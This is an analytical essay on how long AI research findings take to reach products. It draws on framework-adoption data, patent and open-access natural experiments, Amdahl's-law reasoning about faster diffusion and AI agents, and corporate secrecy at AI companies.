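Library dates are also hard to compare because libraries have different standards for accepting methods. Pan contrasts the training frameworks with scikit-learn, an older general machine learning library, which normally accepts an algorithm only once it is widely used, has 200 citations and has been in print for three years. The frameworks took a median of 30 days to add the methods they included. A method from 2025 can therefore seem to have been adopted faster than one from 2015 simply because its library has looser requirements. Even among the seven frameworks, the median ranged from 25 days in verl to 170 in AReaL.

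In five of Pan's cases, the code was available before the paper. REINFORCE++, for example, appeared in a framework 55 days before its paper was posted on arXiv.

Inclusion in a framework may not be a step toward a product. Only four of the 13 model reports named one of the seven frameworks as their training system, and most of the others described in-house software. The reports mentioned 8 of the 13 most widely included methods, so companies and the developers of public frameworks choose many of the same ones. Pan points out that this doesn't show which group adopted them first.

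### Two methods that did not follow the transformer

Capsule networks appeared in October 2017, four months after the transformer, in a paper co-written by the well-known AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In an ordinary image-recognition network, a unit's output represents how strongly a feature is present. A capsule is a group of units that also records the feature's position and angle. Capsules for parts such as a nose and a mouth pass their output to a capsule for a face if their predictions of the face's position match. Capsule networks were very good at recognizing handwritten digits. Other researchers were testing them on harder images by December, and the paper received thousands of citations within a few years.

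By the rule, capsule networks still have no documented product. Capsules reach agreement through several rounds of calculation, which ran slowly on software and chips designed for large, regular multiplications, and their advantage on images of digits didn't carry over well to large photographs. Ordinary networks kept improving in the meantime. Someone may have sold a product that uses capsules without saying so, but a widely used one would probably have left some trace. Early citation was evidently not enough to bring this method to market.

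State-space models have a reputation as slow starters. They read a text while keeping a summary *h* of fixed size, which they update at each step *t* from the new input *x*:

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

The computation in a state-space model grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. S4, the version from October 2021 that made the approach practical, handled very long sequences well but was weaker than transformers at language. Mamba, a version from December 2023, let *B* and some other settings depend on the input, so the model could keep some information and discard the rest. In May 2024 AI21 was offering customers a language model that combined Mamba with a transformer, and Cartesia, a start-up founded by some of S4's authors, launched a voice generator built on state-space models.

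The lag for state-space models is 31 months if counted from S4 and 5 months if counted from Mamba. Both starting points are valid, but they support opposite conclusions about speed. Even the longer lag is only nine months more than the transformer's, and the transformer isn't usually considered slow to reach the market. The bigger difference came after the first sale, when transformers spread to nearly every language product and state-space models didn't.

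Sometimes a method isn't adopted until someone finds a use for it. Pan describes a developer at NVIDIA who added a published correction to one of the company's frameworks in June 2025 and withdrew it after experiments showed no gain. A year later the same correction was added as part of a bug fix, and it now applies to every training run that uses the feature.

### What the successes leave out

Every method in the table, including the two awkward cases, was chosen because it is well known. Pan's study comes closest to correcting for this selection. It identified 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method among 6,939 preprints on language models and reinforcement learning posted between January 2025 and June 2026. Only 37 of the 1,598, or 2.3%, had reached any of the seven frameworks by October 2026. In the month GSPO appeared, 43 other papers proposed such a method, and two of those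 methods were added to a framework.

The median of 30 days therefore describes the few methods that made it. For a typical method there is no lag to report.

Recent papers have had less time to be adopted, so Pan also gives every quarter's papers the same 180 days to be included in common software frameworks. The number included stayed between 5 and 7 a quarter while the number of papers rose from 72 to 386, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. Faster publishing didn't bring more of each quarter's methods into the frameworks. The frameworks added more methods per quarter during 2025, rising from 3 to 10, but some of those came from older papers.

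Rejection explains very little of this. Maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods left out, and Pan found no discussion citing the paper for 96% of the 1,561. Some discussions may have been private, but most methods seem to fail because nobody tries to add them, which a history of famous methods can't show.

The methods that were adopted differed from the rest in ways that have little to do with how soon people could read about them. Among papers from 2025, 41% of those with adopted methods had trained models with at least 30 billion parameters, against 10% of the others. They were also more likely to change only a setting or weight in an existing formula (29% against 9%). In both groups, 44% had released their code, which suggests that public code alone doesn't get a method adopted. However, the comparison covers only 31 papers with adopted methods,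 and it can't separate the effect of larger experiments from the effect of the researchers' wealth.

A fair sample of paper-to-product lags would need to start as Pan did, with papers chosen before anyone knows how they turned out. The conference papers that Li and colleagues collected could serve as a starting list, and they go back far enough to compare decades. Some recent methods appear only in companies' own reports, so the list would also need preprints. Researchers would draw papers at random from each year, decide in advance which paper counts as the origin of a method, and follow every paper for the same number of years. The people searching for products shouldn't know how often each paper had been cited.

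Such a sample would have to be large. If 2% of papers lead to a product, 2,500 papers would yield only about 50 lags from paper to product, and comparing two periods would take twice as many papers. Sampling highly cited papers more heavily would save work, provided the analysis gave them less weight. Papers without a product would stay in the data, recorded as not having led to one yet.

The hardest part would be finding out which methods products use. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, does not specify which of these training methods OpenAI used, and companies often disclose less about models they don't release for download. Researchers could limit the study to companies that publish full technical reports, but those companies may well adopt new methods at a different speed from the rest.

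## Would products come sooner if findings spread sooner?

Suppose a company takes 4 months to learn of a finding and another 20 months to build a product based on it, so the product goes on sale 24 months after the paper appears. If findings spread twice as fast, the company would learn of this one after 2 months and launch the product after 22, shortening the wait by about 8%.

### The most that faster news can save

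Call the time a company takes to learn of a finding *K* and the time it takes to build the product *B*. If news travels *s* times as fast, the wait falls from *K* + *B* to *K*/*s* + *B*, and the share saved is

*K*/(*K* + *B*) × (1 − 1/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the result stays below *K*/(*K* + *B*), the share of the wait that passes before the company learns of the finding. In the example, that limit is 4/24, or 17%. A company that heard of every finding on the day of publication would still need 20 months to build the product. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole.

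The transformer took 22 months to reach Bing, but researchers at Salesforce published work based on it within five. If Microsoft learned of the transformer no later than Salesforce did, learning of it immediately would have brought the launch forward by at most five months, or 23%. The true limit is probably lower, because the Salesforce researchers also needed time to do their work and write it up. Faster diffusion would save no time for a company that builds a product from its own invention, such as Google, which invented BERT and still took a year to put it into its search engine.

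The saving can also fall short of the limit if the company is waiting for something else. If the product needs chips that become affordable only in month 22, hearing of the finding four months earlier brings the launch forward by at most two months.

However, the formula treats *B* as fixed, and wider spread might shorten it. A finding that reaches a company also reaches other researchers, who may correct its faults, write code for it or make it cheaper to run. It may also reach a firm with a better use for it than its inventors have. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) compares companies' patent applications on text-generating software. IBM had the most, with 115, but they covered only 25% of the technical categories in such applications. Google's covered 13% and Microsoft's 12%. Even the largest firms seem to work on only a minority of the technology's possible uses. If a finding never left the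 firm that made it, some products might never exist, and the formula can't account for that loss.

Economists have estimated some of these indirect effects in other fields. They look for cases where a law or a historical accident made some findings easier to obtain than similar ones, and compare what happened next.

### Publishing patents earlier

The United States used to keep a patent application secret until it granted the patent. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) estimates that the change made inventions public about two years earlier on average. The journal version (2023) estimates about 1.5 years.

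They studied 316,563 American patents filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the timing only for the American patents. A boom in some technology after 2000 should have raised citations to both twins.

After the law, the American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years than expected from their European twins. Their first few citations also came 25% to 29% sooner. Hegde and colleagues counted this time from the application, not from publication, so it includes the months saved by earlier publication. Companies' citations to their own patents, which shouldn't depend on publication, showed no consistent rise. That supports the view that the law worked by informing outsiders.

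*Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* examines the same law in the biomedical industry, where inventors often license their inventions to other companies. On average, licensing deals happened about 10 months sooner. A licence is closer to a product than a citation is, although a company may still need years to develop what it has licensed.

These results can be used to estimate how much of the time gained by earlier disclosure led to an earlier response. The figures below are rough because they assume disclosure came earlier by the same average amount for different groups of patents.

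| Response | How much sooner | Share of the 18 to 24 months gained |
|---|---|---|
| First citation, all American patents before and after the law | about 3.5 months | 15–19% |
| First citation, relative to European twins | 8 to 9 months | 33–51% |
| Licensing deal, biomedical patents | about 10 months | 42–56% |

Later inventors and licensees responded sooner, but by at most about half of the 18 to 24 months by which they would have if they had been waiting only to learn of the inventions. Part of the gap arose because the patent office was already granting 17% of the patents within 18 months, so the law did not make those public any sooner, and because anyone could read the European versions of patents also filed in Europe. The rest suggests that many people had heard of the inventions in other ways or were delayed by something other than not knowing about them.

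Earlier disclosure also seems to have reduced duplicated research. Hegde and colleagues infer this from the most similar patents in each field, which became slightly less alike after the law. Firms whose patents became public 16 months sooner than other firms' increased their research spending by about 4%. Neither result shows when products went on sale.

### Making findings easier to read

Before the Internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full collection of American patents had to visit the patent office's headquarters or one of a few designated libraries. The office added many more libraries between 1975 and 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared patenting within 15 miles of each new patent library with patenting around other libraries in the same state that held government documents.

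Patenting near the new libraries rose by between 8% and 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, or 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. More than half of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the region but already in use elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors were learning from distant patents. Some libraries may have applied to join the programme because they expected local invention to grow, but that would explain the result only if librarians had correctly predicted the year as well as the place.

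The increase was largest in chemistry, where patents are unusually informative because they show the exact molecule. In a survey that Furman and colleagues cite, inventors said reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours in chemistry but only 3 in electrical engineering.

They also tell the story of the antibiotic Zithromax, which shows that disclosure can matter a great deal without saving much time. Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds since 1974 and was about to give up in 1980 when its chemists came across a patent from the Yugoslavian firm Pliva for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version six months after Pliva's patent appeared, but American regulators didn't approve the drug until 1991. Pfizer might have had no drug to sell if it had never seen Pliva's patent, but seeing it on the first day would have saved at most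 six months of a wait of about ten years, or 5%.

Two other studies concern papers instead of patents. In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began requiring that papers it funded be free to read online. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, found that the share of these papers that were free to read rose by 50 percentage points. Patents then cited NIH-funded research 12% to 27% more often in their text. Since about half of the papers became newly free, the effect on those papers may have been twice as large.

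The increase probably reflects real use of the research. Bryan and colleagues found that 93% of the citations in a patent's text were in the original application, so lawyers or examiners added few of them later. Papers that the NIH hadn't funded showed no increase, nor did funded papers in journals that the rule didn't affect.

Industry's use of the research grew by an eighth to a quarter, while citations from other academics didn't change, presumably because most of them could already read the papers through their universities. Anyone using academic citations to judge how quickly research was reaching companies would have missed the change. In AI, the reverse could happen, with researchers who already have access citing papers sooner and companies noticing no difference.

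The second study reports an even larger effect. From 2014 the US Department of Energy required its 17 national laboratories to make their papers free to read. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Scientific Research and Technological Development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 300,000 papers from 2012 to 2018 and found that the affected papers were used 42% more in patents on average. Both studies measure how much inventors used the papers, not how soon a product followed.

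### The two studies that reach products

Nearly all of this evidence concerns follow-on invention. A study of the human genome also records whether a finding ended up in a product patients could buy.

The Human Genome Project put every gene it decoded into the public domain. A private company, Celera, published a draft of the genome in 2001, including some genes the public project hadn't yet decoded. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them freely for research, but companies needed a licence to use them commercially. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project decoded it too, in 2002 or 2003.

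Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 of Celera's genes with others that became available in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, leaving less promising ones to Celera. After adjusting for earlier research on each gene, Williams estimates that the restriction on Celera's genes reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

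A cleaner comparison uses only Celera's genes. Some became free in 2002 and others in 2003, and earlier research on a gene didn't predict which year it became free. Once both groups were free, scientists published about as much on one as on the other, but they still knew less about the genes freed later. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. Williams could make this comparison for research but not for diagnostic tests, because she knew which tests existed in 2009 but not when each went on sale.

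The second study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), examines secrecy orders that the American government placed on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. The government cancelled most of the orders together in November 1945. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, which Gross attributes to a missing generation of follow-on work. His case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that it couldn't sell its secret inventions while the orders lasted. Furman and colleagues describe an earlier version of his research, in which new terms from secret chemical patents were also less likely to appear in product catalogues.

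In both cases, however, the restriction did more than slow the spread of information. Companies could read Celera's data from 2001 and lacked only permission to sell products based on them. Du Pont already knew about its own inventions. These studies are good evidence that legal barriers hold back products, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a company that is already free to use a finding learns of it sooner.

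### Why AI has less to gain

Most AI papers are free to read on the day they appear, so they already have the access that these reforms created. No patent office keeps them secret, and few are behind a paywall. The largest delay that earlier posting could remove is the roughly seven months between submitting a paper to a conference and presenting it, and many authors already avoid that delay by posting a preprint.

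Two of the studies suggest that further openness has less effect once access is easy. In an earlier version of the library study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018) found that the boost from a nearby patent library disappeared after the Internet arrived. Hegde and colleagues found that the 1999 law had very little effect on inventions filed through an international system that already published them in one searchable place. The effect was larger for inventions whose foreign counterparts were in Japanese. AI papers on arXiv are in English and in a single free collection, so they most resemble the inventions that the law hardly affected.

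Companies still have to notice a paper and decide it is worth trying, which may take much longer than getting access to it. Li and colleagues' argument is better if it includes this delay. A cautious company might wait until 25 other papers have cited a method before starting work. For that company, *K* is the time to 25 citations, and a fall from 1,150 days to 700 would bring its product forward by about 15 months.

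But the first company to launch a product is unlikely to be one that waits for 25 citations. Suppose five companies could each build a product in 20 months, and they take 1, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months to start. The first launch comes in month 21. If faster citation halves the delay at the four slower companies, their products arrive 3 to 12 months sooner, but the first launch still comes in month 21. Halving the delay at the quickest company as well would bring the first launch forward by only two weeks. Faster diffusion could therefore speed up wide adoption a great deal while barely changing the date of the first launch.

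Faster diffusion can bring the first launch forward if the companies that hear of findings late are better at turning them into products. A hospital software firm might hear of a method a year after an AI laboratory does and still be first to sell a medical product based on it, because it has the customers and the data. If faster diffusion let that firm start earlier, the first launch would come earlier by the same amount. Earlier diffusion probably helps most with specialised products from companies that don't follow AI research closely.

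### Evidence from AI itself

No study of AI is like the one on patent twins. The work on preprints measures citations, and it can't fully separate the effect of early posting from that of the papers' quality. The PyTorch project lists as a question for future studies whether open-source AI leads to more start-ups, more patents or more efficient research.

The closest thing to a causal study is *Open Sourcing GPTs*, which examines the release of Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta gave researchers the model's code and trained parameters on 24 February 2023. The study compares weekly GitHub activity before and after the release for about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models and about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI.

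The language-model researchers were less active in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out LLaMA instead of working on their own projects. Their activity then rose well above its earlier level. The estimated increase relative to the other group ranges from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. Researchers in industry and academia both became more active.

The increase is hard to credit entirely to LLaMA. ChatGPT had come out less than three months earlier, and language-model researchers were already becoming more active before Meta's release. OpenAI then released GPT-4 on 14 March, eighteen days after LLaMA. An analysis that stops before GPT-4 finds a smaller but still sizeable increase, but it can't remove the effect of the excitement that began with ChatGPT. *Open Sourcing GPTs* warns against strong causal claims.

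More code on GitHub doesn't necessarily mean earlier products. In this case, Meta's licence for the first LLaMA prohibited commercial use, much as Celera's terms did for its genes. Meta allowed commercial use when it released LLaMA 2 in July 2023. Researchers could look for a jump in new products after that date, but LLaMA 2 was also a new model, so the comparison would mix the effect of the licence with that of the model's quality.

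Later releases show how quickly people start to use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Use of open-weight models rose sharply after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Use of closed models rose too, because the whole market was growing fast. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the growth the two releases caused. The figures also count requests to models, not new products.

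Even so, releasing a model should bring products sooner than publishing a paper does, because it shortens the building stage as well as spreading the finding. A company that downloads a trained model can skip the most expensive part of the work. In the opening example, a release that cut building from 20 months to 12 would save four times as many months as halving the time it takes to hear of the finding.

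### What still takes time after a company knows

Computing power is often the largest obstacle. A company may understand a training method but be unable to afford the training. *Open Sourcing GPTs* notes that organisations without substantial resources are increasingly unable to surpass the best existing models. Running a model for customers can cost too much even when training it doesn't, as Bing found with BERT.

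Data can be just as hard to get. A paper may describe how to train a model on customers' questions or hospital records, but readers don't receive the data. For example, if other companies had heard of OpenAI's work on human feedback sooner, they still wouldn't have had the requests OpenAI's customers sent it.

Papers also leave out know-how, such as the small choices that make training with human feedback work. When findings spread more widely, more people can work out the missing details and share them. Wider spread can also lower computing costs when other researchers find cheaper ways to run a method, as they did with the transformer. These are the best examples in AI of diffusion shortening the building stage, but they depend on further work by other people, which also takes time.

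A product also has to be more reliable than a demonstration. Suppose a new method cuts a system's error rate from 5% to 1%. That would make a good paper, but a service with a million requests a day would still make 10,000 mistakes. Its maker has to find out which mistakes matter, prevent the worst of them and test the system again after each change. An earlier preprint lets this work start sooner but doesn't reduce it.

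Regulation can delay a product by years or hardly at all. According to research that Williams cites, a laboratory may need only weeks or months to turn the discovery of a genetic link into a clinically validated test, whereas Pfizer's antibiotic took about a decade. Hearing of a finding a few months sooner could therefore shorten the wait for a genetic test considerably, but would hardly matter for an antibiotic. AI products vary in a similar way. A company can add a new training method to a chatbot without anyone's permission, but it may need a regulator's approval to use the same method in a medical device.

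### If AI agents shorten the building stage

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can already read a paper, write the code and run experiments. They could make building a product much faster. If companies still take as long as before to notice a finding, that delay would become a larger share of the time from paper to product.

| Building time | Total wait | Share due to not knowing | Saved by halving the 4 months of not knowing |
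|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 24 months | 17% | 2 months (8%) |
| 10 months | 14 months | 29% | 2 months (14%) |
| 4 months | 8 months | 50% | 2 months (25%) |
| 1 month | 5 months | 80% | 2 months (40%) |

On this view, the small time savings in older industries are a poor guide to AI. Pfizer needed ten years to build on what it had read, but a team with good agents might need a few weeks. Some recent training methods have gone from paper to product in about three months, so even a one-month delay in hearing of them would have been a third of that time.

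The argument is right about shares, but halving the time to learn of a finding saves the same two months in every row of the table. Faster building saves up to 19 months between the first row and the last. If agents make AI products arrive much sooner, it would be a mistake to credit the faster spread of papers.

The evidence so far suggests that agents speed up some parts of building a product much more than others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

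Such a gap could arise because coding is only part of the work on a release. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves the other work unchanged. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had been about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. In the opening example, a 30% faster rate would cut building from 20 months to about 15 and raise the share of the wait due to not knowing from 17% to 21%. That change is meaningful but much smaller than the one in the bottom row of the table.

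This calculation uses the highest estimate for coding and assumes that more releases mean shorter projects. Teams might instead be running more projects at once, each taking as long as before. Most software releases also have nothing to do with new research findings. The gap between coding and releases is therefore better evidence that obstacles remain than of how long they last.

OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimates how often they completed research tasks without help in October, looking at tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated success rate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Serving a model is the step closest to the customer, and it also held up transformers in web search.

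But the success rate across all the tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, so the weak spots may not last. If agents soon write serving code as well as they monitor training, the building stage for a software product could shrink to close to the figure in the bottom row of the table. The remaining obstacles would be ones that code can't remove, such as a shortage of chips, missing data or a regulator's timetable.

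Agents may shorten the first stage as well. A company could have them read every new preprint overnight and test the promising ones, which would bring *K* close to zero even if other researchers were slow to cite the papers. Citation speed would then have even less to do with when a product comes out.

The larger effect might be on which findings get tried at all. Most of the new training methods that Pan counted were not in any common framework, apparently because nobody had tried to add them. If a trial took an agent a few hours instead of taking an engineer a few weeks, companies could test many more of them, including those from papers that hardly anyone had cited.

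## What changes when companies sell first and publish later or never?

The commercialisation lag starts on the day a finding becomes public, so it measures speed properly only if companies publish before they sell. When they don't, the lag can be zero, negative or impossible to calculate.

The lag from paper to product can be zero, negative or impossible to calculate, and all three happen with well-known methods. It is zero for anything new in the DeepSeek-R1 report, which came out with the model. It is negative for the main InstructGPT paper, which came out five weeks after the product. It is impossible to calculate for o1 because OpenAI never published the model's training method.

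When companies delay or withhold papers, the average lag from paper to product can fall even if they develop products no faster. Suppose companies always need 12 months to turn a finding of their own into a product. In one decade they publish all ten of their findings immediately, so the average lag is 12 months. In the next decade they publish four immediately and three on launch day, and never publish the other three. Four lags are now 12 months and three are zero, so the average for the seven published findings falls 43%, to 6.9 months.

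Withholding a paper can also delay a product without changing the measured lag between the two. Suppose an outside company needs 4 months to learn of a paper and another 20 to build a product. If the inventors hold the paper back for 6 months, the company's product goes on sale 30 months after the discovery instead of 24, but still 24 months after the paper is published.

Secrecy needn't delay the first product if the inventors can use the method in a product of their own. It does more harm when another company has a better use for the method.

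Counting from the date of discovery would solve the measurement problem, but usually only the company knows that date. Mansfield got such dates by asking executives. A similar survey of AI companies could even cover unpublished methods, if the companies were willing to answer.

### How much AI companies publish

For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After the release of ChatGPT, leading AI companies began asking staff to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024).

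A July 2026 preprint co-written by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis counts publications by AI start-ups. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reprints Celina Zhao's article about it from the journal Science. Ioannidis and his team identified 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from these companies, and kept only those with a company researcher as first or last author. That left 1,389 peer-reviewed publications and 688 preprints, 2,077 in total.

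More than half of the companies had no such publication. Together, the companies produced about one in a thousand AI papers in 2025. The top 5% of companies, or about 16, received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. OpenAI employs roughly 4,500 people, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more of the papers.

These figures understate how much the industry publishes. They cover only unicorns, which excludes Google, Microsoft and Meta, publicly traded companies that are among the biggest corporate publishers. They also omit papers on which company researchers appear only in the middle of the author list, as well as the blog posts and technical reports where many companies now announce their results. OpenAI's share of citations is weak evidence of how open the company is now, because old papers keep collecting citations for years.

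Large companies may have started moving away from conferences before ChatGPT. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the share of papers at leading conferences acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large companies are turning to their own publication channels. ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to explain the decline.

Other evidence points to continued openness. Industry-funded papers were still three times as likely to be highly cited as papers with other funding. Ioannidis's team found that Chinese start-ups consistently published more than American ones. Chinese companies also describe training methods in technical reports, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese start-ups in the study, released the weights (trained parameters) of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time. According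 to Stanford HAI, China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, although that count includes papers from universities.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), draws on seven current and former researchers. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

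DeepMind seems to have protected its image as well as its methods. Former researchers said it was reluctant to release papers that made Gemini, Google's family of models, look worse than its rivals. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind barred some papers outright.

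According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that under the new process researchers learned early which work they could publish. Both accounts can be true. An embargo on a few dozen papers would barely change the yearly total, but those papers are probably the ones closest to a product.

DeepMind has since moved closer to Google's product business. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the laboratory had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chairman. According to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), the laboratory's new head reports directly to Google's chief executive and doesn't have the title of DeepMind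 CEO. Google says DeepMind will keep its research autonomy. Neither article mentions any relaxation of the embargo.

### What model reports leave out

A company can also publish a report on a model without explaining how it made the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the makers of the most capable models disclose the least about them, and increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without training code, and only four came with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have effectively stopped reporting parameter counts.

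Of these omissions, missing training code matters much more than a missing parameter count to someone who wants to copy a method. The code contains the method itself, along with the small choices that papers tend to leave out, whereas a parameter count gives only the model's size.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Stanford HAI reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Because scores vary so widely between companies, part of the 18-point fall may come from a change in which companies the index covered.

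Companies sometimes release a product before its documentation. Fortune reported in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that usually describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Model cards seldom explain training methods in detail, but they may be an outsider's only official source on what a product contains.

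### Does less co-authorship mean slower transfer?

Machine learning's industry collaboration fell to 11.4% of papers, which Li and colleagues read as slower technology transfer and explain partly by in-house research. But a paper counts if it has even one company author, so replacing a joint project with an in-house one would lower the share only if the company kept the work secret or published it outside the conferences studied.

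The share of papers with a company author can also fall while companies publish more. If 300 of 1,000 papers have a company author in one period and 500 of 4,400 do in the next, the share drops from 30% to 11%, even though companies published two thirds more papers.

The results for other subfields also fit poorly with a general retreat into secret research. From 2020 to 2024, industry collaboration rose rapidly in computer vision and slightly in language processing, two areas where companies had strong commercial reasons for secrecy. Li and colleagues suggest that companies turned from basic optimisation methods to language models and systems that combine several kinds of data. If so, some of the companies' papers may have moved to language and vision conferences.

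Missing data could explain much of the fall. Li and colleagues identify companies from the affiliations in OpenAlex, but their table of highly cited papers lists no institution for PyTorch, a project led by Meta, or for BERT, which came from Google. If a record has no affiliations, their keyword search can't recognise the paper as a company's work.

Their results for international collaboration strengthen this suspicion. In the same period, the share of author pairs from different countries fell to 5.0% in machine learning, far below the other subfields. Li and colleagues suggest that worsening relations between the United States and China caused the drop, but this measure also depends on authors' affiliations, so incomplete records for machine learning papers would lower both figures.

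Funding data also suggest that 11.4% is too low for the share of machine learning papers with a company author. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 10% of machine learning papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged industry funding, nearly as many as in language processing, which had the highest share (11%). They note that counting acknowledgements gives lower figures than counting affiliations. The share with a company author should therefore be well above 10%. The comparison is only approximate because the two studies cover slightly different conferences and years.

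A better test would exclude papers without recorded affiliations and separate those written by companies alone from those written with universities. If companies had moved research in-house but still published it, the share of company-only papers would rise as the share of joint papers fell. If they had kept it secret instead, both shares would fall.

Even a real fall in joint papers wouldn't show that research was taking longer to reach products. Alibaba, for example, was already using GSPO when its researchers published the method. Moving research inside a company can help that company turn it into a product sooner while making it harder for everyone else to do the same.

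### How methods spread without papers

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, analysed public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. According to Nolan, 25% of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI.

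A researcher can join a rival two months into a six-month embargo on their paper. Departing staff usually have a legal duty to keep their old employer's secrets, but they can't forget which approaches failed, and that knowledge could save the new employer months of experiments. Zeki's data cover where people went, but not what they passed on or how soon their new employers used it.

Companies also gain knowledge from universities by hiring researchers. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes a 2025 study that modelled researchers' moves using data from nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of career stage from that of citations. But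 if companies use citations to choose whom to hire, an author whose paper is cited sooner could be hired sooner and bring the method along, even if none of the company's engineers had read the paper.

Competitors can also learn from a product. They can send it questions, study the answers and train their own models on them, although the seller's terms may forbid this. Sometimes the most useful lesson is that customers want the product. Google had invented the transformer, so it learned mainly about demand from ChatGPT's success. Nolan reports that Google declared a "code red" when ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI declared one in late 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals.

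Companies can be slow to learn even from products in plain view. An engineer at DeepMind told Nolan that Google had focused on search and chat in the summer of 2025 and failed to prioritise coding. Rivals were already ahead in coding, and Google took months to recognise the problem.

Open weights spread a model's capabilities more completely than the method used to train it. The files reveal the model's architecture, but they don't include the training data, the training code or a record of what the developers tried and abandoned. If the licence allows, a company can sell a service based on the model without learning how to train the next one.

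### What the three-month gap measures

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to estimate the lead of closed models. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

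Three months is how long it took to match a level of performance, but the methods behind it may have spread much faster or slower. The makers of an open-weight model may have matched a closed model by finding another method that works as well, training on the closed model's answers, or applying an old method with more data and computing power. They may also know the newest methods but lack the chips to use them fully, in which case the methods reached them before their scores caught up.

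The gap also depends on when companies release their models. Suppose a company finds a method, uses it privately for five months and then launches a model. If an open-weight developer adopts the same method and matches the model three months after launch, the gap is three months, even though the method took eight months to spread.

The measured gap also depends on the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap in cybersecurity about twice as long as the one Raschka found for overall performance.

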